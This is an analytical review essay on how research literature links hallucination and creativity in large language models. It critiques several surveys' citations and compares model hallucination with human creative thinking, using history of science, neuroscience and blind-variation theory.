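# Hallucination and creativity in large language models: how the literature links them

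## What hallucination and creativity mean, and four ways to link them

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to continue the text a user types in. Some of its output is fluent but false, or is not supported by the documents the user supplied. Researchers call this hallucination, and most treat it as a defect. Since 2023, a smaller group of papers, including several surveys, has examined whether hallucination is related to creativity, the production of things that are both new and useful. The question is hard to settle because "hallucination" and "creativity" each have several meanings, and "related" can mean at least four different things.

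### How a model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the step with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a raw score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, here 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then draws a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one.

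A setting named temperature controls how far the draw strays from the favourite. If $u_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing word $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, "all" keeps its probability of 0.44. At 0.1 its probability rises to 0.95, and the model writes nearly the same thing every time. At 10 the four words all have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27, so the model is almost equally likely to choose any of them.

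A model that draws tokens this way can easily write a sentence that nobody has written before. Hydari and Iqbal calculate in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of twenty tokens. Nothing in the drawing step marks a sentence as true or false. The 0.44 measures how likely "all" is to come next in text of this kind, not how likely the finished sentence is to be right.

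Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next in the training text. That text does not label statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, and it includes plenty of mistakes and fiction, according to *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model would produce a birthday for a novelist's invented character in the same way, and there an invented date would be acceptable.

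A model may well contain information about truth, even though the sampling step has no separate place for it. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether an answer is accurate, and they stress that their explanation of errors does not depend on word-by-word prediction (people also speak one word at a time). Later training can also teach a model to decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, two of OpenAI's 2025 models had almost the same share of right answers, 22% and 24%. Of all the questions, the first model declined 52% and got 26% wrong, while the second declined 1% and got 75% wrong.

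### What counts as a hallucination

In older work on machine translation and summarisation, a hallucination was output unfaithful to the source text. Researchers divided these hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary which states that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the agency had approved it. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor refutes. In an example from *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date missing from the reference text. Alansari and Luqman note that the addition may be true.

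Because people who use a chatbot often supply no source, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a second division in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or have no verifiable basis in them, such as the statement that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction, the supplied material or the answer's own logic. In their example, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish responds that the capital of France is Paris, which is true but still a hallucination by their definition.

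Papers also define the terms differently. For Kalai and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality, so a true date for Jane Austen's manuscript would not count as one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a distinction between factuality, which must be judged against an outside authority on what is true, and hallucination, which can be judged solely by comparison with the evidence the model should have used.

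Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose defining a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, which excludes an answer that begins "I am not sure but maybe". This definition is sensible for quiz questions but has odd effects when applied to creativity. Their labels require a question with a known right answer, so they cannot apply to a request for new uses of a brick. A bold speculation also stops counting as a hallucination as soon as the model hedges it, even though the idea is the same.

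Any definition of hallucination based on falsehood alone has trouble with fiction. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* that ungrounded content is the goal in a story, and give the Harry Potter books as an example. Alansari and Luqman distinguish creativity from hallucination by intention. They treat creativity as deliberate and hallucination as something that neither the designer nor the user wanted, but they admit a grey zone, since people who are writing or brainstorming may welcome a hallucination. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, base the distinction on what the task permits. They count a repair improvised from the tools listed in the prompt as licensed novelty, and a call to a software function that does not exist as unsupported invention. Their criterion is easier to apply,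 because a reader can check an answer against the prompt but cannot tell from the answer what anybody intended.

### What counts as creative, and how researchers test for it

*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) finds broad agreement that a creative response is both novel and useful, although creativity has many definitions (one count found more than a hundred). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this pairing as standard in psychology, with "effective", "worthwhile" or "appropriate" sometimes replacing "useful". Usefulness matters a great deal here because it separates creativity from what *The Language of Creativity* calls "original nonsense", which a language model at a high temperature can produce without limit.

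The psychologist J. P. Guilford distinguished two kinds of thinking that contribute to creative work. Divergent thinking is a search for many different answers to an open question, and convergent thinking narrows them to the one that works. For example, listing thirty ways to cross a river is divergent thinking, while working out which of them are possible with the available rope is convergent thinking.

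Three tests recur in the research:

- The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking set open-ended problems, and scorers rate the responses for number, statistical rarity, variety of categories and amount of detail.
- In the Alternative Uses Test, people list as many uses as they can for a common object such as a brick, and raters typically score the ideas for novelty and usefulness as well as counting them.
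- In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten words as different from each other as possible, and a program computes the average distance in meaning between them, so that "cat" and "thimble" score higher than "cat" and "dog".

*Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) tried the last of these on 8,914 people. All three mainly measure divergent thinking, and a list of ten unrelated words cannot be true or false and has little practical use.

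That becomes a problem when researchers borrow such tests for language models. Tang and colleagues object that creativity benchmarks reward a rare output without first checking whether the prompt permits it, so the feasible repair and the made-up software function can earn the same score. Hallucination benchmarks penalize every departure from the reference, including those the task invites. A correlation between the two scores could therefore appear merely because one rewards departing from the expected answer and the other penalizes it.

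### Four claims

A paper that links hallucination to creativity may be making any of these claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- *Overlap*: some outputs are both hallucinated and creative. One well-documented case is enough to prove it, and some authors have defined a good kind of hallucination to cover such cases.
- *Covariation*: hallucination and creativity rise and fall together. Someone has to measure both over a range of conditions, and the choice of range matters. A pattern across the temperature settings of one model need not hold across different models.
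- *Shared mechanism*: the same machinery inside the model produces both. The best evidence comes from changing part of that machinery and seeing whether both change.
- *Usefulness*: hallucinations are good raw material for ideas. Good compared with what? The test has to include ideas that started from something else, such as true answers.

Overlap is especially sensitive to how hallucination is defined. Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative definition, under which a hallucination is any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, almost every new idea is a hallucination, so the claim that hallucination and creativity overlap is true but uninteresting. If hallucination means only content that the task does not permit, permitted novelty can never be hallucination, and any overlap must consist of unpermitted content that turns out to be valuable.

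None of the four claims implies another, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a cook uses a chatbot to answer questions about food history and to invent dishes. Here are four ways the facts might turn out.

In the first kitchen, the cook asks how Genoese sailors made their soup, and the chatbot replies that they thickened it with roasted chickpeas and orange peel. The claim is false, but the recipe is new and the soup is excellent, so overlap is true. This happens only once, however. Months with many false statements bring no more new dishes than other months, and false history and new dishes normally come from separate parts of the network. The cook also tries forty other false recipes and throws them all away, while genuine old recipes lead to several good dishes.

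The second chatbot makes only dull mistakes, mostly wrong dates, which inspire nobody. Its new dishes contain no false statements, and they again come from a separate part of the network. Every December, the cook plans a new menu and writes notes on its history, and so asks the chatbot more questions about both dishes and history. Errors and inventions therefore covary, both rising in December and falling in January, because the cook's questions depend on the time of year.

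In the third kitchen, one part of the network supplies unlikely combinations of words, which produce wrong dates in answers about history and new dishes in answers about cooking. The shared mechanism claim is true here, although the wrong dates are as dull and useless as before. The manufacturer then adds a check that makes the chatbot decline history questions it would probably get wrong. This halves the error rate without making the dishes any less inventive.

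The fourth chatbot has separate parts for the two jobs, its two rates are unrelated, and its errors are neither new nor useful in themselves. It gives the wrong boiling point for water on a mountain. The cook spots the mistake, thinks about pressure and comes up with a new way to cook beans. This keeps happening, and the cook gets more good ideas from an hour with the chatbot's errors than from an hour with a reliable textbook. The Usefulness claim is therefore true in this case, although the cook did all the creative thinking.

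Any one of the four claims can be true while the other three are false, so none follows from another. Papers nonetheless move between them. In a single section, Jiang and colleagues go from Copernicus, whose sun-centred system was first dismissed as an error (overlap), to brain studies of creative thinking (shared mechanism), and then to hallucinating models as creative partners (usefulness). Tang and colleagues measured covariation across 79 models and found that the more imaginative ones fabricate less. They acknowledged that this result is correlational, but still concluded that imagination does not derive from hallucination, which is a claim about mechanism. Glazer and colleagues, who object that earlier studies looked only at outputs, altered the internals of two models and report that hallucination and creativity share machinery. The two findings can both be true. If the developers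 of the most imaginative models also build the best checks against error, a comparison across models will show fabrication falling as imagination rises, whether or not the two share machinery inside each model.

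## What the surveys claim and what they cite for it

Shifting from one claim to another does more harm in a survey than in most papers, because later authors can cite the survey's conclusion without checking its sources. Other researchers now cite the February 2024 survey by Jiang and colleagues for the link between hallucination and creativity. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the view that hallucinations have parallels with human innovative thinking. That paper presents HIC-Bench, a test that scores models' answers to open scientific problems for both inventiveness and error.

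Jiang and colleagues ran no experiments. They ask whether hallucination is always harmful, "or does creativity hide in hallucinations?" They suggest in the abstract that hallucinations may help by fostering creativity, then make a stronger claim by the end of the introduction, where they describe a "symbiotic relationship" between the two. After presenting their evidence, they concede that research on the question is still limited.

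### One phase to make things up, another to sort them

In the practical half of the survey, Jiang and colleagues describe a two-phase scheme based on the distinction between divergent and convergent thinking. They combine this distinction with the account of Jeff Pressing, who wrote about musical improvisation and described creativity as an interplay of generating and evaluating. In the divergent phase, somebody gets the model to hallucinate in a way that suits the user's needs. In the convergent phase, a person or a program sorts the results, discards the harmful ones and refines the rest into something usable.

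Suppose a gardener asks a model how to keep a greenhouse warm through the winter without electricity. In the divergent phase, the model might suggest a trench of rotting manure under the benches, a row of water barrels painted black, and a heat-storing moss that does not exist. In the convergent phase, the system first has to recognise that the gardener wanted unusual suggestions. It then has to detect that the moss does not exist before the gardener relies on it, and decide whether any part of the idea, perhaps a living layer of insulation, is worth keeping.

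Jiang and colleagues list training, prompting and conversation under the divergent phase. For training, they cite Colin and colleagues (2016), who compared human flashes of insight with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to handle a task as a set of smaller ones. Prompting means telling the model to come up with something clever, humorous or original. Conversation can take place among several models with different viewpoints that debate one another, or between a model and a person whose ideas feed back into the exchange.

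In the convergent phase, the system must first work out whether the task calls for invention. It must then tell valuable hallucinations from harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that existing classifications treat every hallucination as a fault and have no label for a good one. Finally, the system must score whatever is left. They suggest that a model could review its own output, that several models could judge it together, or that researchers could watch what users do with it.

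Early models did this sorting poorly. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Summers-Stay and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 weigh the pros and cons of 690 unconventional uses for objects to find those that were both original and practical. GPT-3 came up with some surprisingly good ideas but failed to discard the impractical ones. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

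Nearly all the literature that Jiang and colleagues cite in their chapter on harnessing hallucination is about creativity, and they supply the word "hallucination" themselves. Only one of the fifteen works cited has the word in its title. They credit two papers with proving a "hallucination gap" between models, but those papers are titled *MacGyver: Are Large Language Models Creative Problem Solvers?* and *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models*. They also describe the instruction to be clever and original as effective for "human hallucination", citing a study of jazz improvisation.

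The substitution would be harmless under the broad definition, which counts almost every new idea as a hallucination. But the survey opens with narrower definitions based on factuality and faithfulness, and under those the cited methods show at most that training, prompting and debate can make a model more inventive. That doesn't require hallucination, since the gardener's model could have proposed the manure and the barrels without the moss.

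The survey by Jiang and colleagues also shows signs of haste. They judge that the divergent thinking of language models is "still far from human", and cite Koivisto and Grassini (2023), but that paper's title claims only that the *best* humans still outperform AI on one such task. A few lines earlier, they cite for a different purpose a paper by Hubert and colleagues (2023) titled *Artificial Intelligence Is More Creative Than Humans*.

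### Altman, Lee and Wang

For evidence about language models in particular, Jiang and colleagues rely on remarks by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, a mathematical paper, and two other surveys.

Altman was speaking in 2023 with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference. Benioff had already said in his keynote, as Tech Monitor reported, "You can call them hallucinations, but I call them lies." According to Salesforce's text of the interview, Altman answered that much of the value of these systems "is heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate". He said that databases already exist for looking things up, whereas these systems can come up with new ideas. He added that a developer could do "the naive thing" and forbid the model to say anything it was not completely sure of, but the result would lack the magic that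 people like.

Jiang and colleagues use Altman's remark to argue that hallucination is a "cornerstone" of AI's creative potential. Altman's argument was narrower and described a drawback of one crude remedy. A model restricted to statements it is certain of would lose its guesses, its speculations and quite possibly its poems along with its errors, even if the errors contributed nothing to the poems. The more cautious of the two OpenAI models in the SimpleQA comparison showed that gentler remedies exist, at least for factual questions.

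Altman also said, according to TechCentral.ie, that people want these systems to be "creative when you want, and factual when you want", and that OpenAI was working on it. That goal makes sense only if creativity and factuality can be controlled separately, and Jiang and colleagues leave this goal out. At the same event he came closer to their two-phase scheme. IT World Canada reported that he described intelligence as including the ability "to hallucinate, to come up with novel ideas" and to test those ideas in a feedback loop. "Hallucinate" here seems to mean little more than having a new idea. These are the opinions of a well-informed executive with a product to sell, and he offered no data.

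The creativity researcher Oliver Bown, in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, replied that people can be creative without getting all their facts wrong. He describes creative work as a search that combines generating ideas with evaluating them. The search is blind, because nobody knows beforehand where the answer lies, but it is not random, just as a radar beam sweeps blindly yet covers every direction in order. Bown accepts that suspending disbelief for a while may help, much as brainstorming groups put off judgement, but he denies that anyone has to mistake the ideas for facts in the meantime. He therefore agrees with Jiang and colleagues about generating ideas first and evaluating them afterwards, but they disagree about whether generating ideas requires falsehoods.

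The mathematical source is Minhyeok Lee's *A Mathematical Investigation of Hallucination and Creativity in GPT Models* (2023). Jiang and colleagues describe Lee's result once as a correlation between hallucination and creativity, and once as a trade-off between them. Read literally, these descriptions are close to opposites, since a positive correlation means that the two rise together and a trade-off means that getting more of one requires giving up some of the other. Jiang and colleagues probably mean a trade-off between creativity and accuracy, which would fit the correlation. Lee's derivation shows what follows from its assumptions, which still need to be checked against real models.

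Wang (2024), in *LightHouse*, surveys hallucination in models that handle text, images, video, sound and three-dimensional scenes, and reports no experiments. Wang says in a few sentences that hallucinations can sometimes stimulate a model's creativity and that the right balance is hard to strike. Wang then lists ten works as examples of useful hallucination, but connects only two of them with creativity. Seven of the ten use the word in a different sense. In research on images, video and audio, to "hallucinate" data often means to synthesise it on purpose. Wu and colleagues' "Hallucinator", for instance, makes extra training examples for a method that learns by comparing pictures. Another of the ten, by Zhao and colleagues, does concern a model's mistakes, but they used the hallucinated samples to train the model to make fewer of them.

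Jiang and colleagues cite Feng Wang's *LightHouse* as suggesting that the interplay between hallucination and creativity is beneficial. A year later, *Valuable Hallucinations*, by Chen and Bo Wang (2025), made the stronger claim that *LightHouse* "demonstrated beneficial interactions" between the two "in a multimodal AGI model". *LightHouse* contains no such model or demonstration, only a few sentences of opinion on the subject.

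### Who called hallucinating models creative partners

The remaining survey is *A Survey of Hallucination in "Large" Foundation Models* (Rawte, Sheth and Das, 2023). Jiang and colleagues credit it with portraying hallucinating models as "collaborative creative partners", while Chen and Wang credit the same phrase to a journalist, Kyle Wiggers. Yang and colleagues also cite the survey, but for an account of what makes a hallucination intelligent.

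Chen and Wang are right about the phrase "collaborative creative partners", or at least closer to right. Rawte and colleagues devote two paragraphs of their survey to the idea that hallucination is not always harmful. They put the phrase in quotation marks and cite Wiggers for it. His article, *Are AI Models Doomed to Always Hallucinate?*, appeared on the news site TechCrunch in 2023. A phrase in a news story may be the reporter's own or an interviewee's, and none of the three groups says which.

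The claim also grew stronger with repetition. Rawte and colleagues write that hallucinating models *could* serve as creative partners, because their output may contain ideas worth pursuing even when it is not entirely factual. They limit the benefit to creative and artistic work, and add that hallucination is a problem when the statements are false, especially if someone relies on the model for expert knowledge. Jiang and colleagues drop the "could" and write that hallucinating models serve as catalysts for innovative thought.

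Yang and colleagues took their wording from the next sentence, where Rawte and colleagues write, without citing a source, that using hallucination creatively can lead to results or new combinations of ideas that might not readily occur to most people. In the HIC-Bench paper, Yang and colleagues turn this into a description of "this intelligence", meaning results or combinations of ideas that most individuals would be unlikely to produce. The original passage doesn't mention intelligence, and it is about what people can get out of a hallucination by using it well. So Yang and colleagues cite a claim that hallucination can be useful as support for overlap. They cite the same survey again for the idea that intelligent hallucinations are "grounded in plausible reasoning", which doesn't appear in those two paragraphs.

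The papers by Jiang, Chen and Yang support the link between hallucination and creativity with only one news article and one sentence without a citation, though a reader could easily assume that three groups had reached similar conclusions from separate evidence. Neither Rawte and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues compared the ideas people get from a model's false answers with those they get from true ones.

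### Surveys that keep the two apart

Most surveys of hallucination treat it as a fault to detect and remove, as Jiang and colleagues observe. Sahoo, Meharia and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination in Large Language, Image, Video and Audio*, call it arguably the biggest hindrance to the wide adoption of these models. In October 2025, Alansari and Luqman explicitly distinguished hallucination from creativity, crediting the distinction to a 2024 survey. They separate the two by accuracy as well as intention, since hallucinated output is inaccurate and creative output need not be.

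Both tests work in simple cases. In one of Alansari and Luqman's examples, a user asks who first travelled to Mars, and the model answers that Sarah Collins did in 2022. The answer fails both tests because it is false and the user wanted a fact. If the user had asked for the opening of a science fiction story, the same sentence would fit the request, and nobody would take it as fact.

But the tests conflict on the outputs that Jiang and colleagues want to collect. In their divergent phase, someone deliberately provokes the model into hallucinating. A false statement produced this way is still a hallucination by the test of accuracy, but not by the test of intention, because the person intended to get one.

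Intentions can also be mixed. Bown recounts how a supermarket app invented recipes from the ingredients in a customer's basket. The app recommended one of them, an "aromatic water mix", as a refreshing drink, though it would have produced chlorine gas. The customer wanted a new recipe but not a poisonous one, so judging the answer by intention gives no single result. Accuracy is a better test here because the recommendation was false regardless of what anyone wanted.

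Bown would also dispute that creativity is always deliberate. He distinguishes "adaptive" creativity, which combines generation and evaluation to pursue a goal, from "generative" creativity, which has no goal and which he thinks is more common. His examples include accidental scientific discoveries and musical styles that grew out of a successful performer's quirks. If he is right, the test of intention excludes much of what people ordinarily call creative.

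So accuracy is the better of the two tests, but a judge has to apply it to each statement separately. A judge can check whether a proposal for a new kind of bridge gives the correct figure for the strength of steel, even though the proposal itself is neither true nor false.

Neither test can settle whether hallucination and creativity come from the same process inside the model. Whether an invention is welcome depends on what the user wanted, and the same process could produce both welcome and unwelcome inventions. Alansari and Luqman could therefore be right about how to use the two words even if Glazer and colleagues are right about what happens inside the models they altered. Alansari and Luqman are also closer to Jiang and colleagues than their definitions suggest. Since they admit a grey zone, much of the disagreement is about what to call a useful hallucination.

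### The gaps of 2024, two years on

Jiang and colleagues ended with a list of what the field lacked, and by late 2026 researchers had supplied several of the items, most clearly a benchmark. Jiang and colleagues had complained that hardly any datasets existed for studying hallucination and creativity together. For HIC-Bench, Yang and colleagues wrote 100 open-ended tasks in ten scientific fields and collected ten answers to each task from each of six models, 6,000 in all. They used language models as judges, which partly provides the automatic scoring that Jiang and colleagues wanted, and had people check a portion of the verdicts. They acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out literary writing. In 2026 Tang and colleagues added their comparison of imagination and fabrication across 79 models.

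Good hallucinations previously lacked a label, but there are now two, with different criteria. Chen and Wang base theirs on whether a statement that is untrue today could become true, while Yang and colleagues use scores for originality, value and feasibility. Chen and Wang acknowledge that their classification is somewhat subjective and that there is no universally accepted automatic measure of how useful a hallucination is.

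Progress on recognising when a user wants invention is harder to assess. Tang and colleagues distinguish licensed novelty from unsupported invention, which gives a human judge a workable rule. Jiang and colleagues had the more ambitious hope that a model would recognise the difference by itself and adjust its answer.

Jiang and colleagues asked for a theory connecting what psychologists know about creativity with how language models work. Glazer and colleagues' experiments have since provided evidence about the models. This gives such a theory specific results to explain, but does not yet connect them to psychology. Jiang and colleagues also wanted work on images and other media. In 2025, Yang and colleagues still listed benchmarks for such media, and benchmarks in several languages, among their future plans.

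## The comparison with human innovative thinking

The surveys connect human psychology with language models by analogy rather than by theory. People who do original work have many wrong ideas and often can't tell in advance which will be right. They build these ideas from things they already know, and a hallucinating model also makes new things from familiar parts. Bown asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". The model answered "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?", but the subtitle belongs to a different paper, about alternative models of evolution. If a speaker had deliberately combined the two phrases as a lecture title, colleagues might have thought it rather clever. Hallucination could therefore be the machine's counterpart to the process behind human invention, in which case removing it would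 also remove some inventions.

Jiang and colleagues support the analogy with two episodes from the history of science and two works of neuroscience. The psychologist Donald Campbell's 1960 theory of creativity supports it better than any of these.

### Copernicus and Fleming

Jiang and colleagues liken factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the facts or have no basis in them, to the sun-centred system of Copernicus. But the earth does go round the sun, so Copernicus contradicted the accepted opinion of 1543 rather than the facts. Jiang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they compare his system to "seemingly erroneous" output. The example fits better under the definition used by Kalai and colleagues, which also counts conflicts with the training data. By that definition, a model trained only on books from before 1543 would be hallucinating if it said that the earth goes round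 the sun.

A correct new idea will be marked wrong if the answer key is compiled from accepted opinion. The fault then lies with the key, and this is a real problem for anyone who grades models on open questions. But it doesn't follow that answers marked wrong are likely to be good. Copernicus is famous because he was right, and most ideas that were rightly rejected have been forgotten.

A defender could instead point out that Copernicus went beyond his evidence. If the earth moves, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year, and nobody measured such a shift until the 1830s. But he had reasons for his view. He worked from recorded observations of the planets, and his system explained why Mars sometimes seems to travel backwards, which happens when the earth overtakes it. The model that generated false birthdays for Adam Kalai had no comparable basis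 for giving 3 July rather than 15 June. Copernicus also made mistakes, such as keeping the circular motions of ancient astronomy, but these were the least original part of his system.

Jiang and colleagues compare faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the instructions or the supplied material, to Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin. In 1928 a mould contaminated one of Fleming's dishes of bacteria, and he noticed that the bacteria around it had dissolved. This comparison is better in one respect, because a faithfulness hallucination can be true. It works if the model corresponds to the dish, which departed from the plan, and the user corresponds to Fleming, who had the right training to see that the departure was interesting.

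Fleming's dish contained a real substance that killed bacteria, and he could grow more of the mould and test it. A stray sentence from a model comes with no such substance, so the user has to find another way to check whether it corresponds to anything. Fleming also accurately reported something he had not been looking for, which is the opposite of hallucinating. His discovery shows that accidents can be useful to an attentive observer, but it doesn't show whether accidents in generated text are as useful as accidents in a laboratory.

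### What the brain studies measured

In the first neuroscience paper that Jiang and colleagues cite, *To create or to recall?* (2014), Benedek, Jauk and colleagues scanned the brains of 35 young adults during the Alternative Uses Test. The participants had a minute per object to say aloud the uses they thought of, as they came to mind. Afterwards they sorted their ideas into old ones, which they had remembered, and new ones, which had first occurred to them in the scanner. For most people, making a swing from a car tyre would be an old idea, while using the tyre as a picture frame might be a new one. The average participant had about 48 old ideas and 37 new ones. Three raters who did not know which ideas were old and which were new judged the new ones more creative.

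Jiang and colleagues report that creative thinking activates the left prefrontal cortex and the right hippocampus, which is important for memory. They conclude that creativity recombines and extends existing knowledge, "which is similar to hallucination". Benedek and colleagues found activity in both regions, but they measured it over the whole task, in which people produced remembered ideas as well as new ones. When they compared the four seconds before a new idea with the four seconds before a remembered one, they found a difference in the left inferior parietal cortex, which they associate with imagination and mental simulation, but none in the hippocampus. According to *Use or Consequences*, a later paper on tests of divergent thinking, Benedek's group obtained a similar result in a follow-up study.

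Jiang and colleagues are probably right that new ideas recombine old knowledge, because new ideas seem to draw on memory as much as old ones do, with some extra work to put the pieces together. But Benedek and colleagues did not measure hallucination in their experiment, and a person who suggests using a tyre as a picture frame believes nothing false about tyres. Ideas rated more creative were also associated with more activity in a left frontal region that helps to suppress obvious responses. This suggests more control over thinking, although the experiment did not measure control directly. The closest thing to a hallucination in the study was a possible source of error, in which a participant half remembers an idea and sincerely reports it as new.

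The other work is *The Neuroscience of Musical Improvisation* (Beaty, 2015), a review of brain-imaging research. Jiang and colleagues cite it for the claim that improvising jazz musicians use the same brain areas as people making pseudo-random movements. They see this as a sign that creativity is linked to spontaneity, and so to hallucination. The finding about brain areas comes from an experiment by de Manzano and Ullén, which used 18 classically trained pianists rather than jazz musicians. The pianists either improvised melodies or pressed the keys of a small keyboard as randomly as they could. The brain areas used in the two tasks overlapped heavily, and no area was more active in improvising than in random pressing. But it is hard to be random on purpose, because people fall into patterns and have to keep breaking them. Beaty describes the random task as requiring deliberate control,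 and several of the shared areas are involved in such control.

Another experiment in Beaty's review would have supported the analogy better. In *Neural Substrates of Spontaneous Musical Performance*, Limb and Braun (2008) scanned professional jazz pianists (six, according to Beaty) while they improvised or played music they had thoroughly learned. During improvisation, activity fell in outer parts of the prefrontal cortex and rose in a part nearer the middle. Limb and Braun suggest that the players were producing music without the brain processes that usually monitor and direct behaviour. If they are right, the pianists were generating music freely while checking it less, as the analogy requires.

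Beaty reports that two other studies, one of classical pianists and one of jazz players trading four-bar phrases, found more activity in one of the areas that had become less active in Limb and Braun's players. Experience may explain part of the disagreement. In a third study, of 39 pianists, those who had spent more hours improvising had less activity in control regions but stronger connections between some frontal areas, and the researchers suggested that the skill had become automatic. *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Performance* (2016) found that electrical stimulation of one control region helped novice jazz improvisers but hindered experts. In *Creativity in Music* (2025), a study of 16 jazz pianists, the freest improvisation involved networks for executive control and language as well as the default mode network, which is active when the mind wanders.

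Expert improvisers can probably relax their self-monitoring because years of practice have corrected their habits. Training may do something similar for a language model. Studies of musical improvisation can show how people monitor themselves while creating, but not whether creating requires false beliefs, because a melody can't be false.

### Blind variation and selective retention

Campbell proposed that people extend their knowledge by producing ideas or trial actions ("variations") without knowing which will work, then testing them and keeping the successful ones. Failed ideas are therefore a normal part of the process. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, finds much the same idea in a book that Alexander Bain published in 1855, and in the chemist Linus Pauling's advice to "have lots of ideas and throw away the bad ones". "Blind" in the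 title has the same sense as in Bown's comparison with a radar beam.

Simonton, the theory's main advocate among psychologists, describes each idea with three numbers between 0 and 1. The probability $p$ represents how readily the idea comes to mind at first, the utility $u$ how well it turns out to work, and $v$ how much the person knew about its utility beforehand. The creativity of the idea is then

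$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

An idea therefore has to be original, useful and surprising all at once. Take an unusual idea ($p = 0.1$) that works well ($u = 0.9$) and that its author half expected to work ($v = 0.5$). Its creativity is only about 0.41. Simonton calls an idea blind to the extent that $v$ is close to zero. He measures the opposite quality, sightedness, as $s = puv$. The extreme cases look like this:

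| Kind of idea | $p$ | $u$ | $v$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine use of expertise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lucky guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident expectation that fails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle tinkering that leads nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Creative discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A made-up birthday is a good example of a blind variation, since the model offers a date without knowing whether it is right. Simonton argues that nobody can go beyond their expertise without making mistakes, and a model that never guessed could not go beyond what it already knew. The theory therefore gives some support to people who want models to keep guessing. But a failed idea can be as blind as a successful one, and a false birthday has no utility as an answer, so its creativity is zero whatever $p$ and $v$ are.

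A hallucination also reaches the user without going through Campbell's second step. The model states an invented birthday in the same tone as a date that appeared often in its training data, so the user mistakes this blind guess for knowledge and has no reason to test it.

Campbell's theory has had critics for decades. Gabora (2013), in *Why the Creative Process is Not Darwinian*, criticizes Simonton's version, which compared creativity to natural selection. Darwin had to explain how change builds up in living things that do not inherit the traits their parents acquired. Gabora argues that creative thought presents no such puzzle, because a thinker can improve an idea and keep the improvement. By 2022 Simonton had given up both the comparison with Darwin and the treatment of "blind" as "random", and he acknowledged that Campbell had never made either claim.

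A more serious objection is that people do not search blindly. *Honing Theory* (2016) cites evidence that remote associations guide the search, and reports that this led Simonton to a "partially sighted" version of the theory. His formulas allow for partly sighted ideas, since one with $p = 0.5$, $u = 1$ and $v = 0.5$ scores 0.25 for both creativity and sightedness. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the dispute has lasted so long because neither side defined creativity or blindness. Another reply, in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, is that the knowledge guiding a search came from earlier trial and error.

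Precise definitions create a different problem, because if creativity includes surprise, creative ideas are partly blind by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. *Without Miracles* concedes that theories of this kind can look like tautologies. Simonton responds with predictions that could fail. He expects creative people usually to produce many useless ideas, with no steady improvement from one to the next, and sometimes to return to an idea they had put aside, as Picasso did in his sketches for *Guernica*. If highly creative people generally got their best ideas at the first attempt, he would accept that the theory was wrong about them. Benedek and colleagues found that more creative ideas tended to come later in the minute. This doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction of no steady improvement, because their raters gave a single score for originality and appropriateness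 together, so the ideas may have become more original without becoming more useful.

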